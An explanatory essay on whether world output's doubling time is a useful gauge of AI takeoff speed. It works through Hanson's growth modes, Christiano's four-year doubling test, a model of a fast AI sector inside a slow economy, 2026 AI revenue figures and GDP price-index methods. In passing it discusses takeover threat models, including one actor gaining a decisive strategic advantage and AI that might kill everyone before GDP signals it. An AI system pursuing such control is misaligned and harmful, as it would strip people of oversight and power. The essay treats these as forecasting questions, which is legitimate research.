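# Is the economic doubling time a meaningful measure when technology speeds up abruptly and the rest of the economy lags?

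## What the economic doubling time is and why it is doubted

The economic doubling time is how long total output would take to double at its current growth rate. Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence use it to describe how fast the world is changing or might change. But it may not mean much if technology speeds up abruptly while the industries, laws and institutions that have to adapt to it lag behind.

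### Output and its doublings

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Final" means sold to the last user, so the steel in a car is counted only as part of the car's value. Real GDP adjusts for changes in the general price level, so that it measures changes in the amount produced. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP, and is always given in real terms here.

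If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting size. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 2 percent a year means a doubling time of 35 years, 7 percent means a little over 10 years, and 100 percent means exactly one year. The usual shortcut, 70 divided by the percentage growth, works well at low rates and badly at high ones (at 100 percent it gives about eight months).

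Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7 percent a year. He tests the conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5 percent or less during this century, which implies a doubling time of 28 years or more.

A doubling time calculated from a single year's growth is a projection, because the growth rate may change long before the economy has doubled. Historians can instead measure how long past doublings took. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so if each is shorter than the last, the growth rate is rising.

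### Hanson's growth modes

The measure entered thinking about AI through studies of long-run history. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he then worked, Roodman credits the economist Robin Hanson as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over a comparably long span.

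No one recorded world output before the last century or two. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, relied on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred early output from population estimates, reasoning that consumption per head stayed roughly constant for most of the past. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones that drew on genetic evidence, and the resulting series has 54 data points over two million years. For most of that span, "output" is therefore close to a head count, and Hanson's unit is one human being at subsistence income.

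Hanson described the series as a succession of growth modes, each a broad way of making a living with its own constant doubling time. A new mode starts out tiny, grows faster than the old one and eventually overtakes it. He tried simply adding the modes, but in the revision of May 2000 he prefers to combine an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is a plain sum when a = 1. If a is above 1, the modes substitute for each other and the changeover is sharp, while if a is below 1, they complement each other and the changeover is gradual.

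| Mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| (no clear meaning) | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The 58-year term seems to serve only to smooth the transition to industry, which a simple sum would make too abrupt. In the preferred model, the power a is 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson finds this plausible because farming competed with hunting for land and labor, whereas industry and farming improved each other. The transition to industry is so gradual in the model that industry becomes the larger part only in 2020.

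Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next transition brought a similar jump, the new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He mentioned computers that substitute for most human labor as one possible cause. In the abstract of the final version, he writes more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time in days. A later restatement, *Testing My Growth Model*, gives a doubling time of a month or less.

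Caution is warranted because the estimate of a doubling time in weeks rests on three earlier jumps in speed, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting bands. The date of the next transition is even less certain, and the preferred model puts it anywhere from 1976 to 2120, depending on what one assumes to be similar from one growth mode to the next. World output growth has also not sped up since Hanson made his estimate. He put the doubling time around 2000 at about 15 years, and Roodman's later figure is 19.

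Hanson's account implies that a new mode of growth can exist in small quantities long before it noticeably affects total growth. His example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He also worked through a hypothetical transition to a mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks. In 2040 the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value, and in 2041 by 6 percent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040, so someone who watched only total output would have had six years' notice.

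Roodman fitted a smooth curve instead of separate growth modes. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, which he estimates at 0.55. Without the full model's random shocks and depreciation, each doubling takes about 32 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman accepts that infinite output is physically impossible, and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look.

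### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws on the same history in his forecasts about AI. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, again using De Long's estimates: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next doubling, which ended in 1995, took longer, at 20 years, and the one after that was still incomplete after more than 20. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, also finds that growth in the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend. Anyone who expects doublings to shorten again has to explain why, and Christiano expects AI to be the cause.

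Takeoff is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. His categories did not specify what would count as the start and the finish. In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that needs only output figures. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. By the same ratio, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

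Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year. If growth runs at 10, 20, 20 and 30 percent in successive years and then jumps to 100 percent, output multiplies by 2.06 before the jump, and the takeoff counts as slow. If growth stays at 4 percent for those four years and then jumps to 100 percent, output rises by only 17 percent before the jump, and the takeoff counts as fast. A takeoff that is slow in this sense but lasts a few years would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

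Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is generally easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world first, raising growth to perhaps 50 percent a year, before stronger ones raise it to 100 percent. He expected years to pass between those two growth rates. He thought the historical record supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

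Christiano thought the best argument on the other side compares humans with chimpanzees. If the last systems before very powerful AI are like chimpanzees, they will be of little economic use, and growth may look ordinary until very powerful AI arrives. He found the comparison weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers build AI systems to be useful at every stage.

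The disagreement affects what people should prepare for. Christiano expects very powerful AI to arrive in a world already in upheaval. His opponents expect it to arrive in a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor take complete control of the world. Output growth can distinguish these situations only if it rises along with AI's other effects. Christiano assumed it would, because he considered output a good barometer of those effects, explicitly including large military advantages.

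*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* calls the test arbitrary and sees no reason to consider the worlds that pass it separately. Larsen also warns that people take "slow" to imply other things, such as that the public will have taken notice or that AI will be easier to make safe. He would rather estimate the time between named milestones.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines the length of a takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Given that AI matching humans arrives by 2100, the estimated chance of a takeoff shorter than three years is about 50 percent when the tasks are those of the whole economy, and about 30 percent when they are those of AI research alone. The second figure is lower because the author expects research to be automated first, so the measured period starts earlier.

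### Checking the definition against history

Christiano's expectation is somewhat less appealing if economies have often jumped to fast growth without an intermediate stage. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested this on Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, most of which come from De Long. For each date, the group calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for another doubling that had ended before that one began and had taken no more than four times as long.

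The test found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years on record. The second exception is inferred from very few data points. Toward the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken around 45,000 years at that pace. AI Impacts links this exception to the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

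A third episode comes close to breaking the rule. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and the 1,200 years before 1300 contain no doubling. However, the 1,200 years ending in 1200 do contain one, which satisfies the rule. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, and there has been no fast takeoff since 3000 BC. This agrees with Hanson's sharp transition to farming and smooth transition to industry, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both studies rely on De Long's series. The exceptions also fall where that series is weakest, in millennia for which "output" is a guess at the size of the population. AI Impacts' page also has a notice from May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the check was temporarily wrong. A participant in the discussion of *Does economic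 history point toward a singularity*, who had written a heavily mathematical paper on the subject, conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate. The check shows that fast takeoffs, defined this way, have been rare at most, but it does not show how often an economy with modern records would produce one.

### The doubt

Daniel Kokotajlo was the corresponding author for that check, and the doubt about the doubling time arose in a discussion of his work on a related question. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) returns to his earlier claim that one faction could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a soft takeoff, by which he means roughly an Industrial Revolution ten to a hundred times as fast. He withdrew one step of the argument, about how a leader's head start changes when everyone speeds up.

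A reader replied in the comments that the kinds of technological progress closest to AI may be much easier to speed up than the kinds that adapt to them. If so, the reader suggested, the economic doubling time "stops being so meaningful", because society could speed up along with its technology in earlier accelerations but might not be able to this time. The reader gave the example of secrecy. A leader's discoveries reach its rivals through leaks, theft and spying, which depend largely on people and institutions. If discoveries come much faster but secrets escape at the old pace, the leader can keep far more discoveries to itself.

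Kokotajlo agreed about the direction of the effect but was unsure of its size. He said only that a decisive strategic advantage is probably more likely this time than in the past. He had already argued, in a separate post, against using GDP to measure AI progress.

The objection succeeds in full only if three claims hold. The first is that a sector can grow very fast for years while barely affecting total output, as scientific publishing did in the eighteenth century. The second is that the rest of the economy and its institutions adapt late to a new technology, and will continue to do so even when AI does much of the work. The third is that who gains control over whom depends more on the gap between fast technology and slow adaptation than on the size of total output. If the adaptation lag turns out to be short, total output soon reflects changes in the fast sector, and the doubling time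 is only a somewhat late indicator. If the lag is long but power still follows total output, the doubling time remains the barometer that Christiano took it to be.

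## How a fast-growing sector shows up in total output

Simple arithmetic shows how a sector can speed ahead for years without much effect on the total. Suppose the economy has a fast sector, where technology is accelerating, and slow sectors, which make up everything else. If the fast sector has a share s of output at the start of the year and grows at rate f, while the slow sectors grow at rate d, total growth over the year is

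s × f + (1 − s) × d

The growth rate of total output is the average of the fast-growing sector's growth rate and that of the rest of the economy, weighted by each part's share of output. A sector that doubles in a year adds 20 percentage points to total growth if it started as a fifth of the economy, and 0.1 points if it started as a thousandth.

Take a fast sector that begins at 0.1 percent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the slow sectors grow by 3 percent.

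| Year | Fast sector's share at the start | Total growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.6% | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 8.6% | 80% | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 48% | 432% | 5 months |

The economy's doubling time falls sharply in three years because the fast sector's share of output rises, even though the sector's own growth rate stays constant. In the year before the table begins, when the sector made up about 0.01 percent of output, it shortened the economy's doubling time from 23.4 years to 22.8.

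The slower the sector grows, the longer this quiet period lasts. To get from 0.1 percent of output to half of it, a sector has to grow about a thousandfold relative to everything else. That takes three years if the sector grows tenfold each year and a little over ten if it doubles each year. Because these shares measure spending, falling prices can shrink a sector's share even while it produces more.

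### The dispute over the four-year test

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* applies this reasoning to Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. The post divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part grows faster and eventually overtakes the rest, but it has no major effect on the total until it is close to transforming the world. Such a takeoff could be slow in technology but fast in GDP. For the four-year doubling to come first, growth in total output would have to speed up well before AI took over, and the post describes this as hard to picture.

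Christiano replied that this was the wrong curve. He considered the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, and human output also grew a little, so the total had already more than doubled, which makes this a slow takeoff by his definition.

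He then wrote that on the "perfect complements model" the question is roughly whether AI output grows by more or less than three times a year. "Complements" must be a slip, because a plain sum describes perfect substitutes. Perfect complements are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so adding more of one does nothing without more of the other.

### Deriving the boundary

Christiano worked through only the case of tripling, but the same model gives an answer for any growth rate. Let human output stay flat at 1, and let AI output be a at the start of some year and multiply by r each year. Total output is 1 + a at the start of the year and 1 + ra at the end. It doubles during that year if

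1 + ra = 2(1 + a)

which gives a = 1/(r − 2). This is the size AI output must reach, relative to human output, before the first one-year doubling can begin. If r is 2 or less, there is no such doubling, because flat human output always holds total growth below 100 percent.

Four years earlier, AI output was a/r⁴, so total output grew by a factor of (1 + a)/(1 + a/r⁴) over the four years before the first one-year doubling. Growth speeds up throughout, so if total output did not double in those four years, it did not double in any earlier four-year period. The table gives the result for four values of r, first with flat human output and then with human output growing by 3 percent a year.

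| Yearly multiple of AI output (r) | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the total over the previous four years, human output flat | The same, human output growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% | 213% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 119% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 26% |

(The second column assumes flat human output. With 3 percent growth the percentages in it are slightly lower.)

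A takeoff counts as slow if total output grew by at least 100 percent. A takeoff with r = 2.5 meets this threshold easily, but one with r = 4 or r = 10 does not. At r = 3, a takeoff falls just short if human output is flat and meets the threshold if human output grows by 3 percent, so Christiano's example of tripling depends on the human growth he mentions in passing. The highest r that counts as slow is about 2.97 with flat human output and about 3.23 with 3 percent growth.

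The word "complete" matters in the definition that AI Impacts quotes. Without it, every takeoff would meet the definition, because any year in which output doubles is also part of some four-year period in which output at least doubles.

A follow-up comment under the post proposed a simpler story, in which AI's economic value doubles each year and takes world output from roughly $100 trillion to $200 trillion in 2033. In the additive model, that cannot happen while people still produce anything, because at r = 2 total growth approaches 100 percent a year without reaching it. The commenter chose doubling to match the one-year criterion, but the AI sector would have to more than double in a year for total output to double.

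### How likely Christiano thought a fast takeoff was

Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance when he first proposed the definition, and raised this to between 40 and 50 percent in his reply to the post. He also thought that AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, which would mean a fast takeoff in the bare model.

But he put nearly all of his probability for a fast takeoff on worlds close to the boundary. He gave less than 10 percent, and falling, to what he called "teleportation" scenarios, a word he took from a discussion by Rob Bensinger. So his higher estimate doesn't mean he moved toward the view that powerful AI will arrive out of nowhere. In the four years before the first one-year doubling, output grows by 108 percent at r = 2.9 and by 89 percent at r = 3.1. The first takeoff counts as slow and the second as fast, though people living through them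 would hardly notice a difference.

He expected the real takeoff to be considerably slower than the additive model implies, mainly because of complementarity. If people and AI systems make each other more productive, they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. He saw massive complementarity in the present economy, and gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that one source of it, the limited length of the tasks AI can complete, would alone make the takeoff unambiguously slow.

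In Hanson's formula for combining growth modes, the power a determines how AI output and human output combine into the total. When a is 1, the total is their plain sum. When a is one half, the total also includes twice the square root of their product. Suppose that what AI could produce alone quadruples every year while human output stays flat. In the four years before the first one-year doubling, the total grows by 50 percent with the plain sum and by 167 percent with a at one half, which changes the takeoff from fast to slow. With a at one half, AI adds to the total earlier because even a little of it makes people more productive, and later the fixed supply of human work keeps growth from rising as steeply.

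One participant in the discussion cited Amdahl's law and thought complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice. Under this rule from computing, the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. Applied to work, it suggests that people would slow down a team that also included much faster machines, so the large gains would come only from removing the people altogether. The participant said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind on this point. Christiano granted that full automation might have big advantages of this kind, but thought some complementarity would clearly remain.

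Christiano's other reasons concern what AI progress requires. Capital grows more slowly than the supply of AI labor, and AI research needs new computers and large experimental training runs as well as researchers. Doubling the number of researchers would therefore not double the results, partly because people working on the same problems duplicate each other's efforts. He did not think any of these factors alone would make the takeoff slow, but each means AI has to improve faster for the takeoff to be fast. He also noted that part of the current pace came from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to multiply once it has reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

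On the other side, he pointed out that AI systems may do very different work from people. Only a small minority of people do AI research, but almost all AI systems might, because AI labor is flexible and pay in the field is very high. If half of all AI output went back into AI research, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. In the model, r itself would rise while AI was still roughly a thousandth of the economy. Valuing the work at actual wages reduces this effect, since wages in AI might be 10 or 100 times the typical wage. He doubted, though, that a large fraction of GDP would flow to AI companies in time.

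He also expected the economic return on additional AI systems, which he considered very small at the time, to eventually at least match the return on additional human labor. Economic value would then grow faster than the computing devoted to AI, and higher returns would attract more investment.

Christiano thought that some reasonable ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. Much depends on how one values AI research compared with other mental work. He suggested treating human mental work as equally valuable in every field, which he considered a fair reading of his original claim, though not the most charitable one. The most charitable reading would value everything on Earth as alien accountants would, according to its future returns. On that reading, he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely, because research that was about to transform the economy would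 already count as enormously valuable.

### AI revenue against world output

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. He guessed that annual revenue was then in the billions of dollars, perhaps growing two- to fourfold each year. If revenue reached tens of trillions before AI became transformative, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend strongly on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

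Two of the largest AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since published or leaked enough revenue figures to compare with his guess. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives revenue from the filing for each year since 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue from an amended filing. OpenAI has made no such filing. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters report, gives its second-quarter revenue and earlier annualized figures, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue.

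| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | no figure |
| 2024 | $386 million | $6 billion annualized |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $20 billion annualized, at the start of 2026 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest annualized figure | $81 billion, end of October 2026 | $50 billion, end of November 2026 |

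Some of these figures are more reliable than others. US rules require auditors to check the yearly accounts in a filing like Anthropic's, but not part-year accounts, so its 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate. All of OpenAI's figures are unaudited, and its third-quarter revenue comes from one unnamed person.

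Annualized revenue is even weaker evidence. Companies often calculate it by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. OpenAI instead adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's November figure comes from unnamed sources. The figure for the end of September is better supported, because OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said publicly that the company had finished the quarter close to $50 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports Anthropic's October figure, which the company itself disclosed.

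OpenAI's September figure for annualized revenue was earlier reported as nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills 2026) corrected it to $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's, which include sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon. OpenAI leaves those sales out. The choice of accounting method can therefore change an AI company's apparent size by about 40 percent without any change in what it produces.

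In the third quarter of 2026 the two companies together took in about $27 billion, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That is 0.11 percent of world output, using the round figure of about $100 trillion from the discussion of the post. Their combined share was below 0.01 percent in 2024 and is now about the same as the fast sector's share in the first year of the worked example.

They have grown more slowly than that sector. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026), Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 9.4 in 2024 and by 11.9 in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year, from a much larger base. The reported growth rates imply that the two companies' combined revenue was roughly $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025,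 so it grew about 5.6-fold in a year.

In the additive model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows 5.6-fold a year (r = 5.6). The first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output reached 28 percent of human output, and the total would have grown by only 28 percent over the previous four years. At that pace, AI revenue would take a little over three years to reach 28 percent of human output from its level in the third quarter of 2026.

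There are already signs that the pace will not hold. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140 percent from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47 percent from the second to the third. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.6 in a year. In October Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, while OpenAI's barely moved between the end of September and the end of November. If OpenAI's was flat in October, the combined figure rose by about 8 percent that month. At that rate it would multiply by 2.6 in a year, which is on the slow side of the boundary. One month of partly leaked figures is too little to support a forecast, but it shows how easily the model's result changes.

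Even the two companies' 5.6-fold growth is hard to see in total output. If all their revenue counted as output, its growth over the year would have added about 0.09 percentage points to world growth. In a world economy otherwise growing at 3 percent a year, that would shorten the doubling time from 23.4 years to 22.8.

GDP counts their value added, not their full revenue. Value added is what a company sells less what it buys from other companies to produce it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue on computing and infrastructure. According to CNA, these costs include fees to cloud providers, rented data center capacity, equipment leases and energy bills. Subtracting all of them leaves $7.3 billion, or 45 percent of revenue, before deducting anything else that Anthropic buys. Much of the spending on computing and infrastructure becomes value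 added at cloud companies, so a broad definition of the AI sector would include it. Adding Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies' sales to Anthropic would count that spending twice.

The two companies are also only part of the sector, which includes the AI products of Google, Microsoft, Meta and many others. And revenue excludes whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. When the customer is a business, that gain appears in GDP as more output in some other industry, where it is hard to identify as an effect of AI.

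World output may also be the wrong total for comparison if AI can replace only some kinds of work. In a document meant to attract investors, Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The two companies' share of this total is about 0.3 percent. Using the smaller total matters less than it appears to, because a sector growing 5.6-fold a year grows 2.5-fold, the ratio of $100 trillion to $40 trillion, in about six months.

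AI revenue is now in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, the range in which Christiano thought the answer would depend on the value of speculative investments. When he wrote, investors valued AI as a whole at perhaps the low hundreds of billions. OpenAI's latest financing valued that company alone at $1.25 trillion, and reports of the valuation Anthropic sought before its listing range from about $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Christiano's alien accountants might take these valuations as evidence that AI already matters a great deal. GDP doesn't count them, because a rise in a company's share price is not production.

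### What the four-year test detects

In the additive model, whether a takeoff is slow or fast depends only on r, which can stay constant throughout. When the sector grows tenfold a year, there is no jump at any point, but total output grows by only 26 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Conversely, a takeoff can count as slow even when technology jumps. Suppose AI output is 1 percent of human output and grows by 10 percent a year, until a breakthrough makes it multiply by 2.5 each year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins nearly six years after the breakthrough. Total output nearly triples in the four years before that doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. The jump happened too long before total output responded to affect the result.

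Christiano's companion test uses periods of eight and two years instead of four and one, and it can give a different answer. In the additive model with flat human output, its boundary is annual growth by a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.7. A sector that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year therefore passes the four-year test but fails the eight-year one, so the same steady growth counts as slow by the first test and fast by the second. At the start of the first two-year doubling, AI output is 24 percent of human output, and the total has grown by only about 24 percent in the previous eight years.

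The four-year test detects how fast the AI sector grows once it is large enough to affect total output, and how easily AI substitutes for people. Both bear on Christiano's original concern, which was whether very powerful AI would arrive in a world already in upheaval. But a fast result does not mean that the world would still be ordinary when such AI arrived. Even if AI output grew tenfold annually, it would reach about $12.5 trillion a year before the first one-year doubling began, alongside $100 trillion from the rest of the economy. A year before that, it would have been $1.25 trillion, so governments and competitors would have had a year to react.

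## How real GDP weighs goods whose prices collapse

The additive model treats AI output and human output as amounts of the same thing. Real economies produce different kinds of goods, and adding computers to haircuts requires a price for each. When technology makes some goods much cheaper, measured output can double once or five times depending on which prices are used.

### One event and three growth rates

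Suppose an economy makes 100 units each of two goods, and every unit costs $1. A breakthrough then raises output of the first good to 10,000 units and lowers its price to 1 cent, while the second good's output and price don't change. People spend $200 before and after, half of it on each good.

Output rises 50.5-fold at the old prices, from $200 to $10,100, but only 1.98-fold at the new prices, from $101 to $200. The first calculation is a Laspeyres index and the second is a Paasche index. The Fisher index is their geometric mean, √(50.5 × 1.98), which is 10.

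If the change happens at a steady pace over four years, after a long period without growth, then whether it counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's four-year test depends on the index.

| Method | Growth over four years | Doublings | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 50.5-fold | 5.7 | Fast takeoff |
| New prices | 1.98-fold | 1.0 | No completed doubling yet |
| Fisher index | 10-fold | 3.3 | Slow takeoff |

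At the old prices, output more than doubles in the first year, with no earlier doubling. On the Fisher index, it grows by 78 percent every year, so it takes about 14 months to double. At the new prices, it never quite doubles.

### What national statisticians do

From the early 1950s until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated how fast the US economy grew in 1998 using different base years. The last column converts his growth rates into doubling times.

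| Base year for prices | US growth in 1998 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% | 16 years |
| 1990 | 6.5% | 11 years |
| 1980 | 18.8% | 4.0 years |
| 1970 | 37.4% | 2.2 years |

Quantities tend to grow fastest for goods whose relative prices fall, so older prices give the fastest-growing goods more weight than newer prices would. Computers made this problem severe in the United States. Whelan thinks his figures understate the pattern because he used broader categories of goods than BEA does.

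BEA now uses a chained index. It calculates growth between each pair of neighboring years with the Fisher formula, using only those two years' prices, and then multiplies the yearly results together. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) explains that these growth rates do not depend on the choice of base year. Statistics Canada has preferred the same method since 2001.

The international standard for national accounts recommends chain-linked measures over constant prices, according to an IMF manual. *Fixed Base Year vs. Chain Linking in National Accounts* (Dippelsman, Josyula and Métreau, 2016) reports that most advanced economies have switched to chain-linking, but some African countries have hesitated, partly because it requires more data and computation. The IMF does not report constant-price GDP in a common currency for the world as a whole, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*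 (2025). A doubling time for gross world product is therefore based on national figures that do not all use the same method.

Chained dollar amounts for individual sectors do not sum to chained GDP, so subtracting a fast sector's real output from the total does not correctly measure growth in the slower ones. US real GDP grew by 3.8 percent a year from 1996 to 1998, and subtracting real computer output seems to leave growth of only 2.1 percent for everything else. Whelan gives this as an example of a mistake, because the subtraction removes far more than computers had contributed to the chained total. Shares of current spending, which the previous section used, avoid the error.

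Statisticians must also judge what counts as a unit. BEA adjusts its computer figures for quality, so a more powerful machine counts as more output. One way to do this is the hedonic method, which statistically estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic. BEA warns that the simpler method of tracking the price of an identical product works less well when quality changes quickly. AI services pose the same difficulty because they change with each new model.

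Late adoption can also lower chained growth permanently. Suppose, with the same two goods, that the first good's price falls tenfold in each of two years. If buyers use ten times as much of it each year, chained output grows tenfold over the two years. If they respond to each price cut a year late, the economy ends with the same prices and quantities, but chained output grows only 2.6-fold, because most of the additional units arrive when they are already cheap. If they wait until the price has reached 1 cent before using more, it grows 1.98-fold. An adaptation lag can therefore both delay and reduce the growth that a technology adds to GDP.

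### Wentworth's argument and the reply

Wentworth (2021) notes in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that US real GDP had grown about sixfold since 1960. But he thought any one of several things he was using, such as his laptop, smartphone or internet connection, would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. By that reckoning, output should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

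He says this is because statisticians use recent prices. The price of a transistor has fallen, by his guess, a trillionfold, so at today's prices all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, and those in a modern chip are worth no more than the chip. Goods that stayed expensive, such as real estate, dominate the total. Real GDP growth therefore mostly tracks the output of goods that technology has revolutionized least.

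Wentworth once treated the smoothness of past GDP growth as strong evidence against a sudden jump in AI, but he came to think it was almost no evidence, because real GDP could look smooth even after a massive jump. The goods that AI had not made cheaper, even if they were only paintings by the old masters, would dominate the calculation. A later reviewer of his post uses this argument to say that GDP cannot serve as a warning, against people who expect AI to raise it drastically before killing everyone.

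The argument works best when real GDP is calculated at fixed recent prices, but the US series Wentworth began with is chained. He acknowledged this and thought the long-run conclusion was much the same, but granted that with chaining, a revolution in one sector raises measured growth for a few years. That temporary rise matters if measured growth is used as a fire alarm. If the whole change in the two-good example happened within a year, the Fisher index would record tenfold growth in that year.

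GDP values each small change at what buyers would pay for it at the time, and a reader argued in the comments that this is the right way to judge a revolution's importance. No one today can buy wine made in 2058 at any price, but in 2058 it will be cheap, and hardly anyone will think this collapse in price has transformed the world. If a cheaper good is truly valuable, people keep wanting more of it, so its price falls slowly as its quantity grows and it keeps its weight in GDP.

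Wentworth answered that a price reflects the value of one more unit, which can be low even when the whole supply matters enormously. He also thought that when a revolution lowers a good's price by more than it raises consumption, the GDP curve would look almost the same as if the revolution had never happened. The reader asked for a model in which this was true.

A formula like the one Hanson used to combine growth modes gives a simple example. Two goods begin with equal shares of spending, the quantity of the second stays fixed, and statisticians update the weights continuously. The result depends on how strongly buyers respond when the first good becomes cheaper relative to the second.

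| Response to a 100-fold fall in relative price | Growth of output if the first good's quantity rises 100-fold | Growth of output if it rises 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity rises 10-fold | 1.98-fold | 2.00-fold |
| Quantity rises 100-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Quantity rises 10,000-fold | 30-fold | 2,550-fold |

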